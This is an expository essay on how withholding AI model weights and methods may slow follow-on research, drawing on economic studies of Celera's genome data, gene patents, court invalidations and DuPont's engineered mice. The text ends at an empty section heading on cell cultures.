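# Secrecy about AI model weights and methods, and its effect on follow-on research

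## What is withheld in AI, and how the effect of secrecy can be measured

Secrecy about AI models means withholding a trained model, the methods that produced it, or both. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from a vast body of text to predict how text continues and can, after further training, answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights and offer the model only through their own service or not at all, which makes it closed. Method secrecy means withholding the architecture, training data, training recipe and experimental results behind a model, and a company can practise it whether or not it releases the weights.

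Withholding a model affects more people than its would-be users because later research builds on earlier results, materials and tools. A researcher who cannot get one of these must recreate it, find a substitute or turn to another problem. One effect is duplicated work. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* predicts that teams at rival companies and researchers outside them will repeat safety work that a laboratory has kept internal.

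It is far from obvious how much secrecy hinders research in total, or whose research it hinders. A leading developer knows its own methods and has the staff and computing power to reinvent much of what its rivals hide, while a university group lacks these advantages. The same act of secrecy may therefore set the university back a great deal and the rival developer hardly at all, and an average over the two would describe neither. A study of whether follow-on research (the later work that builds on an earlier result, material or tool) slows when developers withhold weights and methods also has to measure whose research slows, and by how much. The answer matters both to people who regret the closing of the field and to those who would use secrecy to slow it for the sake of safety.

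### Ideas, weights and access

Developers can withhold an idea, a material or the use of a tool, and outsiders have different ways round each loss.

Post-training is the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published a post-training recipe, Tülu 3, together with weights, data and code. Lambert (2026), one of its makers, lists it among the key open models for research in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. Anthropic and OpenAI have published no complete recipe for their current Claude and GPT models. Such recipes are hard to keep secret because they are ideas. A second team may find the same method, an employee may take it to a new job, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),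 a study from the research organisation RAND, treats such ideas as assets to guard in their own right, with measures that extend to remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. The study leaves each organisation to decide which ideas to protect by weighing an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

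Model weights are a research material, like a laboratory's cell culture. If they are not released, a researcher who wants them has to repeat the training run and pay for the computing power. With the weights, a researcher can retrain the model for a new purpose, examine the numbers inside it, and return to exactly the same version a year later. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", his own included. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that add training data and code, so that others can replicate the model as well as modify it. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and open-source models because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, names a mass reduction in open data as a crucial obstacle to fully open work.

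Customers can use a hosted model as a tool while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. They send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). This may be enough for someone who wants help with code, but not for someone who wants to know why the model answers as it does. Both depend on a service that the developer can alter, ration or end. Developers can also withhold use altogether. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at the two companies worry about releasing models they have already built. Outsiders cannot test these models.

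Releases often mix the three. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K3, but Lambert notes that the licence requires a separate agreement from large firms that run the model as a paid service, with a threshold of $20 million. Courts have not yet tested much of this kind of licensing. It is also common for a company to sell access to a model, keep the weights and publish a paper on part of the method. Evidence about one kind of withholding therefore does not automatically apply to another. For example, a study of engineered laboratory mice bears more directly on weights than on training recipes, because researchers have to obtain the mice from somebody who breeds them.

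### How closed the field is in late 2026

The leading models, such as Claude and GPT, are closed and available only through their developers. Outsiders who want weights must use weaker models. In April, the best open-weight models scored three to six points below the best closed ones on Artificial Analysis' capability index, where the top score was 60 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

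Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Lambert's timeline of key releases opens with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and Meta and the French company Mistral account for most of the entries in its first two years. The entries for 2026 are all Chinese, with three versions of Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The top four models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* are also Chinese. American companies still release weights, such as Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, but academics anywhere who need the strongest available weights depend largely on the decisions of a few Chinese firms.

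Companies have also become more secretive about their methods. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that by early 2024 top AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former scientists in a spring 2025 report that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its competitive edge. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher, quoted in an extract on Slashdot, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the 2017 work on the architecture behind today's language models. The Information reported that Meta also imposed additional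 review on its fundamental research laboratory, and that the change so bothered Yann LeCun, the laboratory's co-founder, that he talked of resigning as its chief scientist.

These accounts come from unnamed insiders, but they fit what outsiders can observe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores each year how much the developers of large models disclose, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. Scores varied widely, with IBM reaching 95, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which in 2025 added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have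 sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, for fear that findings could reveal trade secrets.

A 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his colleagues measures how much AI companies contribute to the scientific literature. 许 (2026) reported the results for a Chinese science newspaper in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. The team identified all 317 AI companies that were privately held and worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025, and counted the papers on which a company researcher was first or corresponding author, positions that indicate a leading role. It found 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5 per cent of companies, about sixteen, received over 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. OpenAI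 has about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had five or more such papers. In 2025 the companies produced about 0.1 per cent of all AI papers.

The preprint's findings are too narrow to show that AI companies hide their work. Ioannidis and his colleagues did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals, Avijit Ghosh of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face told 许. Ghosh cares less about the venue than about whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it, and a count of papers does not measure that. The sample also excludes publicly traded companies, including Google and Meta, two of the field's most prolific publishers. And a start-up that sells software built on someone else's model may have no method worth hiding.

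Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told 许 that a drug company can publish a finding and still hold a patent on it, but an AI company gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the transformer paper as the standard cautionary tale, because Google patented aspects of the technology and nobody pays Google for it. If that is right, secrecy might help research, because a company that can keep its results secret has more reason to fund the work. The net effect could then be positive or negative, and reasoning alone will not settle which.

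### Comparing like with like

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who heads the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules would hinder technological advance. The obvious way to check such a forecast is to compare follow-on work on open and closed projects, but these projects can differ in ways other than openness. Suppose researchers write 200 papers a year about an open-weight model and 300 about a closed one. This would not show that closing a model encourages research. Companies tend to keep back the models they expect to earn most from, which are usually the better ones, and better models attract more attention whether or not they are open. Researchers might have written 500 papers about the closed model if it had been open. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of openness, because a group that releases weights usually wants people to use them, so it writes good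 documentation and courts users, which itself leads to more follow-on work.

Statistical controls can account only for recorded differences. *Is there a "secret sauce" in AI development?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) describes a careful study in which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson used regressions on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate the contributions of computing power, algorithmic progress common to the whole field, and advantages specific to each company. A company's advantage may include secret methods, but it may just as well reflect better staff or better data, and measuring it does not show what other people would have done with the secrets.

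Economists therefore look for natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that change access for some cases but not for comparable others. Examples are a court ruling, a new law, or a licence agreement that two parties sign for their own reasons. The method works best when nobody chose the affected cases for how promising they were. A company that opens an old model the week it launches a better one changes access, but it chooses that moment because the old model is losing value, and researchers may neglect the model for the same reason.

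Researchers usually analyse such an event with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group. In an invented example, a company charges for access to 50 datasets, while 50 similar datasets have always been free. A court then orders the company to open its datasets. The table gives the average number of papers per dataset per year.

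| | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets the court opened | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Datasets that were always free | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the free datasets from the change in the opened ones. The opened datasets rose from four papers per dataset per year to nine after the ruling, while the free datasets rose from ten to twelve, so the estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 papers per dataset per year. If the opened datasets would have gained the same two papers without the ruling, they would have reached 4 + 2 = 6, so nine is a rise of 50 per cent. Comparing the two groups only after the ruling would miss this effect, because nine is fewer than twelve. Measuring only the change in the opened datasets would overstate it as five papers, because the free datasets gained two over the same period without any ruling.

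This reasoning assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the event, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the event. "Alike" can mean by the same number of papers or by the same proportion, and the estimate depends on which is assumed. If the opened datasets would have grown by 20 per cent, as the free ones did, they would have reached 4.8, and nine is almost 88 per cent above that. Assuming growth by the same number of papers gives a different estimate from the same four numbers.

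The event must also not affect the comparison group, but researchers have limited time, so work on one dataset can displace work on another. Suppose that both groups would have gained three papers per dataset without the ruling, and that each free dataset then lost one paper because its users moved to the newly opened data. The table would be the same. But the opened datasets would have reached seven papers anyway, so the ruling added only two papers to each. Subtracting the paper lost by each free dataset leaves a net gain to the field of one paper per pair of datasets, compared with the method's estimate of three. A popular open-weight model could draw work away from its rivals in the same way, and AI researchers follow one another so closely that an unaffected group is hard to find.

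### What the studies count

The studies of secrecy count citations, new researchers, products or records, and each of these counts can change without any change in the pace of discovery. A citation shows that a later author mentioned a work, but not that the later work was any good, and famous work is cited whether or not anyone can get the materials behind it. Counts of new researchers, meaning people or institutions that publish on a subject for the first time, are better evidence of whose research slows, but a hundred newcomers may advance a field less than one experienced team. Products such as a diagnostic test show that knowledge has reached users, though regulators and markets also affect which products appear and when.

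Records, the best scores so far on a benchmark or in a contest, come closest to measuring progress because they show what the best available method can do. But each record covers only one task with fixed rules, and competitors can raise it by tuning their entries to that task without learning much that is useful elsewhere.

A 50 per cent rise in any of these counts does not mean that a field moves 50 per cent faster, because the gain in speed depends on the research elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research input rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 10 per cent more research would speed up progress by about 5 per cent.

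The effect of secrecy is also hard to measure in AI because much of the work on the most capable models is never published. If closing models drew talented people out of universities and into the companies that build these models, the number of papers would fall while capabilities kept rising, and paper counts would show a slowdown that had not happened at the frontier. Record scores could instead hide a slowdown among outside researchers. A company might use its unpublished results to reach a new high score while dozens of outside groups spent the year repeating experiments it had already finished, and the scores would show only the company's gain.

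## Human genes: Celera's restricted data and patents on published findings

The sequencing of the human genome gave economists a comparison that is hard to find in AI. Two organisations sequenced the same genes at the same time, but one posted its results within a day and the other restricted them for up to two years. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one or more proteins, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. Researchers who know the sequence can look for variants that cause disease, and laboratories can then offer tests for those variants. Economists can therefore count the papers and products that result from work on each gene.

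### One genome, two sets of rules

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 Celera, a new company led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to sequence the genome in three years. The public project then moved its target up to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and by 2003 had covered every gene in Celera's draft. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) uses this overlap to measure how much Celera's restrictions reduced later research.

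The heads of the largest laboratories in the public project had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to post every sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera also let anyone look at its data, on its website or on a free DVD, but users first had to agree not to commercialise the data or pass them on. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish what they found. Because nobody could redistribute the data, Celera was able to sell them to larger institutions. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities and non-profit institutes between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. Researchers who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. The buyers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said that three drug companies that had signed up "didn't want to wait for it."

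Celera's terms resemble a restrictive licence, such as the one for Kimi K3, more than outright secrecy, because scientists who could accept the conditions got the sequences.

### What happened to Celera's genes

Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the 27,882 known ones, that Celera sequenced before the public project did. Her comparison group was the 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. She followed both groups to 2009 in a database of links between genes and traits, many of them diseases. For each gene she counted the papers on such links and noted whether the database recorded any link, under both a lower and a higher standard of certainty. She also checked whether a voluntary directory of laboratories listed a diagnostic test that used the gene. Tests are a useful check on the paper counts because a company may never publish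 its research but has to advertise a test to sell it.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Share with a known link to a trait, lower standard | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Share with a known link to a trait, higher standard | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

On these raw figures, Celera's genes had 41 per cent fewer papers. Williams calculates that if they had matched the others, scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers and laboratories would have offered about 40 more tests.

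The raw gap exaggerates the effect of Celera's terms, because the two groups of genes differed from the start. Part of the public project first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, while Celera was more often first to sequence genes that few people had a reason to study. The number of papers published on each gene between 1970 and 2000 is a rough measure of how promising it looked beforehand, and Celera's genes had fewer than the rest in every one of those years. Adjusting for these earlier papers cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.33 papers per gene, and also adjusting for the gene's position on its chromosome cut it to 0.26. The gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.3.

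Williams summarises the adjusted results as a reduction of 20 to 30 per cent, but the individual estimates range more widely. With both adjustments, and relative to the average gene, the shortfall is 12 per cent for papers, 17 per cent for links at the higher standard, 22 per cent for diagnostic tests and 28 per cent for links at the lower standard. The standard error of the estimate for papers implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 22 per cent. Research on Celera's genes almost certainly fell short, but the size of the shortfall is quite uncertain.

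Earlier papers are only a rough guide to a gene's promise, so Williams also used a difference-in-differences design, comparing each gene with itself before and after it became free. This removes the effect of anything about a gene that stays constant, such as its medical importance. While Celera alone had a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, against an average of 0.24, and it was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait. Papers rose in the first year that a gene was free and then stayed at the higher level. If scientists had merely been holding back finished papers until Celera's terms lapsed, the number would have risen and then fallen.

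A drop of 0.11 papers from an average of 0.24 is 45 per cent, far more than the 12 per cent from the adjusted comparison between groups. Timing may account for some of the difference. Research on a newly sequenced gene takes time to start, and all of Celera's genes were new in 2001, whereas the public project had released many of the others earlier. Some of the rise in 2002 and 2003 could therefore have come from scientists starting work on new genes.

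Williams avoided this problem by leaving out the public genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The order looks close to random, because earlier papers on a gene did not predict how soon the project sequenced it. Scientists had published about equally on both groups in 2001. Publication on each group rose in the year its genes became free, and from 2003 on scientists published on both at similar rates. But through 2009, a smaller share of the 2003 group than of the 2002 group had a known link to a trait. In every year, the 2003 group's share was statistically indistinguishable from the 2002 group's share one year earlier.

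One extra year of restriction therefore delayed research on these genes by about a year, and scientists had not caught up by the end of the data. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than a precise estimate of zero, and the gap between the groups was significant at the 5 per cent level only in 2007 and 2008. But this result is the closest the study comes to measuring delay, and a full year is surprisingly long given that academics could read the data free of charge.

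### Why people with access held back

Academics were unsure what they had agreed to. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics hoped to turn their research into products during the biotechnology boom, and Celera's terms did not allow that without a licence. Celera was also applying for patents on the same genes. Most of the applications never became patents, but nobody could be sure of that at the time.

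Companies faced a more awkward choice about when to ask for a licence. In Williams's example, the drug company Pfizer wants to develop a test based on a Celera gene. If Pfizer asks before doing the research, it has to tell Celera its idea, and Celera, which made gene-based products of its own, could copy it. If Pfizer asks afterwards, it has already spent its money and has little bargaining power. Celera does not know what the test costs to develop and may ask for a fee that would make the test unprofitable. In theory the two should settle terms before the research starts, but according to a study of licensing that Williams cites, companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23 per cent of their licences that early.

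The 20 to 30 per cent loss applies to Celera's genes, and the loss to science as a whole may be smaller. Scientists who avoided a Celera gene may have worked on a public one instead, which would make the estimate too high, as in the invented example of the 100 datasets. Surveys suggest that some biomedical researchers switch projects when they cannot get data, but Williams could not measure how many did so here.

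Celera may also have sped up the public project, which moved its finishing date forward by two years after the company appeared. Many observers at the time credited Celera. If they were right, research on most genes started sooner because a company hoped to profit from restricted data, and that gain could outweigh the loss on 1,682 genes. Williams takes Celera's entry as given and estimates only the loss caused by its terms. She suggests that a government might have avoided that loss and kept the benefit by paying Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain.

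### Patents on genes

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, normally for twenty years, in exchange for a public description of it. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, examined whether patents on human genes also held back research. They linked the exact sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific work and commercial investment. Genes that inventors later patented had already looked more valuable than the others. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would therefore be biased in favor of patents, whereas the raw Celera comparison was biased against the company's terms.

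One remedy is to compare genes in accepted patent applications only with genes in rejected ones. Someone thought each of these genes worth an application, which makes the two groups more alike. They may still differ, because an examiner may have rejected the weaker applications. Sampat and Williams therefore also used differences between examiners, some of whom grant patents more readily than others. Which examiner an application gets is unrelated to the gene, provided that the patent office does not send the more promising genes to the more lenient examiners.

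Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strict examiners grant patents on 50 per cent of genes and lenient examiners on 70 per cent, and that the genes later attract an average of 2.00 and 1.96 papers respectively. The lenient examiners granted 20 more patents per hundred genes, and their genes averaged 0.04 fewer papers, so each additional patent reduced later research by 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2 papers, or 10 per cent. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any chance difference between the groups by five, so a study of this kind needs a great many genes to rule out a moderate effect.

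Sampat and Williams concluded from both approaches that gene patents have had, on average, "no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation". Concluding that the effect is small is stronger than failing to detect one, since a study with too little data would also detect nothing. But the average would barely change if patents on a few genes had seriously obstructed research.

### Why a patent may do less than a contract

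Two studies of human genes, which share an author, found that Celera's terms clearly reduced follow-on research and that patents barely reduced it. The difference may come from how the restrictions worked. A scientist can read a patented sequence and share it without signing anything, whereas Celera's users had to accept a contract before they saw the data and could not pass the data on. A patent owner also has to discover an infringement and decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost, which it may not be against a university laboratory. Celera could enforce its terms by refusing to supply the data.

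Sampat and Williams also made a narrower comparison, between genes in accepted and rejected patent applications. Since 2001 the US patent office has published most applications before deciding on them, so genes in the two groups were typically equally public. The difference was the right to exclude others that came with a patent. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of keeping a sequence secret. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, treats the effect of disclosure as a separate question from whether patents hinder follow-on work.

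Weaker patents could make more research secret. Four US Supreme Court rulings narrowed what inventors can patent, partly out of concern for later innovation, and one, *Alice Corp v. CLS Bank*, struck down claims on software. Williams (2015), in a review also called *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, points out that companies that lose patents may turn to trade secrets, so judging such rulings requires comparing the drawbacks of patents and trade secrets. A ruling that removes patent protection from a published idea helps people who build on it, but it may lead the next company with such an idea to keep it secret.

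### Patents that follow publication

Scientists often both publish and patent a discovery. The patent office takes years to decide, so for a while anyone can build on the discovery with no patent in force. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005; journal version 2007) uses this delay to study what changes when the patent is granted. Because the finding is public throughout, the study tests the effect of the legal right alone.

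Murray and Stern took all 340 research articles that the journal *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found that in 169 cases the authors had also obtained a US patent on the work. On average the patent came 37.5 months after the article. Before 2001 the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, so many readers would not have known that a patent was coming. Murray and Stern counted each article's citations in every year to 2002. After the grant, annual citations fell by 9 to 17 per cent relative to the trend for comparable articles. The 9 per cent comes from the estimate with the tightest controls, which compares each article's citations before and after the grant. The decline grew with time and exceeded 25 per cent four years after the grant, though the estimates for single years are imprecise.

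The decline was concentrated among articles with no authors from private companies. Murray and Stern suggest that readers expect a company to patent its work and allow for this from the start, while a patent on a university's discovery surprises them. The decline was also steeper when the patent cited many earlier patents, as one would expect if researchers have trouble dealing with several owners at once. Patents on research tools did not have a larger effect than other patents, although critics had worried most about tools.

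These estimates assume parallel citation trends for patented and unpatented articles. Patented articles started with 15 to 18 per cent more citations a year, and they might have been papers that attract attention early and fade fast. Murray and Stern addressed this by comparing only patented articles, using differences in how soon the patents came, and again found a decline. They interpreted the missing citations as a sign that researchers gave up between one in eleven and one in six follow-on projects, but some researchers may instead have carried on and cited another paper, or moved their work into companies that do not publish.

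This result, considered alongside the gene study, shows that a patent on a public finding can discourage some research. The loss is smaller than most of the losses Williams found under Celera's terms, at least in the first years after the patent is granted.

### Patents that courts struck down

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied the invalidation of patents in fields well beyond biology. They collected 1,357 rulings on patent validity that the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit issued between 1983 and 2008. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39 per cent of these cases. For each patent, they counted the later patents by other owners that cited it in the five years after the ruling. Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has invalidated them, so citations remain a usable measure.

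Owners of valuable technology spend more on lawyers, and valuable technology also attracts more follow-on work. Patents that survive in court could therefore collect more citations for reasons unrelated to the ruling. Galasso and Schankerman got round this with the way the court chooses its judges. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, subject to their availability and a balanced mix of work, and a majority decides. The judges varied greatly, from one who voted against the patent in 24 per cent of cases to one who did so in 76 per cent. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the shares of other cases in which the three judges voted against the patent, the chance that at least two of them do so in this case is

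f₁f₂f₃ + f₁f₂(1 − f₃) + f₁(1 − f₂)f₃ + (1 − f₁)f₂f₃.

A panel of three judges who each vote to invalidate 30 per cent of patents would strike down a patent about 22 per cent of the time. If each judge votes to invalidate 60 per cent, the figure rises to about 65 per cent. The assignment of judges therefore changes a patent's chance of surviving without changing the value of the technology, much as the assignment of an examiner changes a gene's chance of being patented.

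When the court struck down a patent, later citations to it rose by about 50 per cent on average, so an intact patent cut follow-on work by about a third. The rise did not begin until two years after the ruling, which fits new research projects better than publicity from the case. For most patents the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gains came from a small group of patents that judges were otherwise unlikely to strike down.

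The effect appeared in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (which here include biotechnology), but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. Galasso and Schankerman attribute this to how widely patent ownership is spread among firms. A computer or electronic device uses patented components owned by many firms, and the maker of a new one may have to negotiate with each of them. They also had records of new products for medical instruments and drugs, which, like the citations, showed an effect in medical instruments and none in drugs.

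Firm size mattered as much as the field. Striking down a large company's patent led more small firms to build on it, but there was no significant effect when the patent belonged to a small or medium-sized firm. Large companies and small followers seem to be the ones that fail to agree on a licence.

Galasso and Schankerman set out a simple model of how this happens, illustrated here with invented numbers. A follow-on product costs 60 to develop and is worth either 100 or 80, and only the follower knows which. The patent owner can make a single offer. The follower would accept a fee of 20 in either case, but a fee of 40 only if the product is worth 100. If the owner puts the chance of the higher value at 60 per cent, asking for 40 brings in 24 on average, which is more than a certain 20. The owner therefore asks for 40, and the product is developed only when it is worth 100, which is 60 per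 cent of the time.

Without a patent, two rival followers may each hold back for fear that the other will get there first, since both would lose money if they split the market evenly on average. In the model, each invests with a probability that leaves the other indifferent, and the product appears about 88 per cent of the time. In this case the patent hinders follow-on work. If the owner instead puts the chance of the higher value at 30 per cent, it asks for 20 and the product always appears, compared with about 81 per cent of the time without a patent. A patent can therefore help later research by deciding who does it, or hinder it because the owner misjudges what the follower can pay. An obvious example of the second outcome is a large company dealing with a small firm it knows little about.

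The 50 per cent applies to patents whose validity is disputed in this court, which are unusually valuable and make up only about one US patent in 2,000. Galasso and Schankerman expect a smaller effect among all patents. They also stress that a court removes a patent after the invention exists, so their estimate does not account for any inventions that nobody would have made without the prospect of a patent.

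### From genes and patents to AI models

The transformer is the closest case in AI to a patented gene, and its free use despite Google's patents fits what Sampat and Williams found. The court rulings give some reason for caution, because in some fields, including computing, patents did block follow-on work by small firms. If a large AI company began to enforce its patents on published methods, it could hurt start-ups even if university research went on as before.

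Downloadable weights with a restrictive licence are closer to Celera's data. Celera's case suggests that such a licence can deter people its wording does not exclude, as Celera's terms deterred the scientist who was unsure about her students. It also suggests that the loss of follow-on research can continue after the restriction ends.

Closed weights and secret methods restrict researchers more than anything in these four studies did. Scientists could read Celera's sequences, the articles on patented findings and the patents in the court cases, and they knew whom to ask for a licence. A researcher cannot ask for a licence to a training recipe whose existence the company has not revealed. Celera's terms also had, in effect, an expiry date, which closed models lack. For both reasons, the loss to follow-on research could be larger than 20 to 30 per cent.

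A closed AI model can be easier to replace than a restricted gene sequence. Each gene has its own sequence, so a biologist who would not accept Celera's terms had to wait for the public project to sequence that gene. A researcher who needs a model that can write software has several to choose from, some with open weights, and may lose little when one company withholds its weights. But a researcher studying why Claude in particular behaves as it does, like the biologist, has no substitute, and no public project is under way to reproduce Claude's weights.

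## Engineered mice and stored cell cultures: what happens when research materials become available

Anyone who could read the sequence of a Celera gene had what they needed to study it, because a sequence is information. Experimenting on a research material, such as a new strain of engineered mouse, requires the material itself, even when a paper describes every step of making it. To make such a mouse, a biologist injects foreign DNA into mouse eggs, transplants the eggs into females and breeds from the offspring that carry the change. In the 1990s this took at least 18 months and skills that many laboratories lacked.

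Even a complete technical report does not give researchers a model's weights, just as a paper about an engineered mouse does not give them the mouse. Research materials are therefore a closer comparison for weights than gene data or patents are. Two studies co-written by the economist Scott Stern measured what biologists did when materials became easier to get.

### DuPont's mice

Biologists use mice to study cancer and other human diseases. For most of the twentieth century they relied on strains with spontaneous mutations, and in the 1980s they learned to engineer the mutations they wanted. Mario Capecchi's group at the University of Utah developed the knock-out method, which deletes a chosen gene. Philip Leder at Harvard, with some funding from the chemical company DuPont, inserted genes that make a mouse prone to cancer, creating what became known as the Oncomouse. DuPont scientists developed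 Cre-lox, which can switch a gene off in only one tissue or organ.

All three methods were patented. Utah never enforced its patent, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository in Maine, supplied knock-out mice at roughly the cost of producing them. DuPont controlled the patents on the other two methods and required even academics to get a licence. Licensees had to report their progress to DuPont every year, accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product that resulted.

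Very few institutions signed. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director, Ken Paigen, announced that the laboratory would supply Oncomice without a licence, so academics could get them if they were willing to risk a lawsuit. No public repository stocked Cre-lox mice. A biologist who wanted one had to ask its maker, who often expected co-authorship in return.

The US National Institutes of Health reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Oncomice a year later. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to complete a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse. DuPont also gave up its claim on later discoveries. The agreements covered researchers at non-profit institutions, so companies still had to deal with DuPont.

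### How research on the mice changed

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the two agreements as a natural experiment. Biologists who work with an engineered mouse usually cite the paper that introduced it, so citations of that paper are a fair measure of follow-on research. They linked 2,171 mice to papers published between 1987 and 1998. The agreements opened access to 130 of them, 28 Cre-lox mice and 102 Oncomice. The comparison group was 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 mice with spontaneous mutations, which academics could get freely throughout.

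In a 2009 version of the paper, they followed citations to 2006 and allowed the year of each agreement and the following year for new work to be published. After that, annual citations of the newly opened mice were 30 per cent higher than expected from the comparison group's record. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 47 per cent. Aghion (2016) presented the same estimates in a lecture in *Économie de la science*.

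Research on these mice rose by 30 per cent on opening, so it had been running about 23 per cent below its open level (1 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.77). That is within the 20 to 30 per cent reduction that Williams reported for Celera's genes. The rise also lasted, with citations up by 22 per cent in the first three years after the allowance for publication and by 43 per cent later, which is hard to explain as a backlog of postponed projects.

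The increase in citations was 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice and 27 per cent for Oncomice. A smaller increase for Oncomice is to be expected, since the Jackson Laboratory had supplied them all along, but with only 28 Cre-lox mice the estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. The two groups differed more clearly in the type of research that cited them. Citations of Cre-lox mice rose by 120 per cent in basic science journals and did not change in applied journals. Citations of Oncomice rose by 57 per cent in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. Murray and colleagues' explanation is that Cre-lox researchers had lacked the mouse itself, whereas Oncomouse researchers had the mouse but feared DuPont's claims if their work led towards a product.

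The comparison is valid only if the timing of the agreements was unrelated to any surge of interest in these mice. Academics had lobbied for easier access throughout the 1990s, and the NIH could have reached a deal in almost any of those years. Before the agreements, citations of the mice they covered showed no significant upward trend, though the estimates for single years are imprecise.

The estimated 30 per cent increase measures how much more people used these materials, so it is an upper limit on how much the volume of research in biology as a whole grew. Murray and colleagues believe that researchers deterred by the licence had done different projects instead. If so, some of the new work on DuPont's mice replaced work on other mice. On the sample's averages, the 130 opened mice together received roughly 1,700 citations a year, and the knock-out mice about 40,000. Even if all of the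 500 or so extra citations had come at the expense of knock-out mice, the knock-out total would have fallen by little more than 1 per cent. The 30 per cent estimate would hardly have changed, even though the total amount of research would not have grown.

The 2016 paper found no reduction in the creation of new engineered mice, although an economist might expect the agreements to discourage it, because a maker who cannot control later uses earns less from the mice. A companion paper, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2010), found no apparent effect on companies' patenting with Cre-lox, which fits an agreement written for academics.

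This result gives little evidence about whether a company would go on training expensive models if it had to release the weights. Academics made many of the mice and gained publications and citations from them, which easier access increases. An AI company's decision is more like DuPont's decision to develop Cre-lox, which it made years before the agreements, when it could still expect licence income. Murray and colleagues do not address how to reward that initial development.

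### Cell cultures that moved to a public repository

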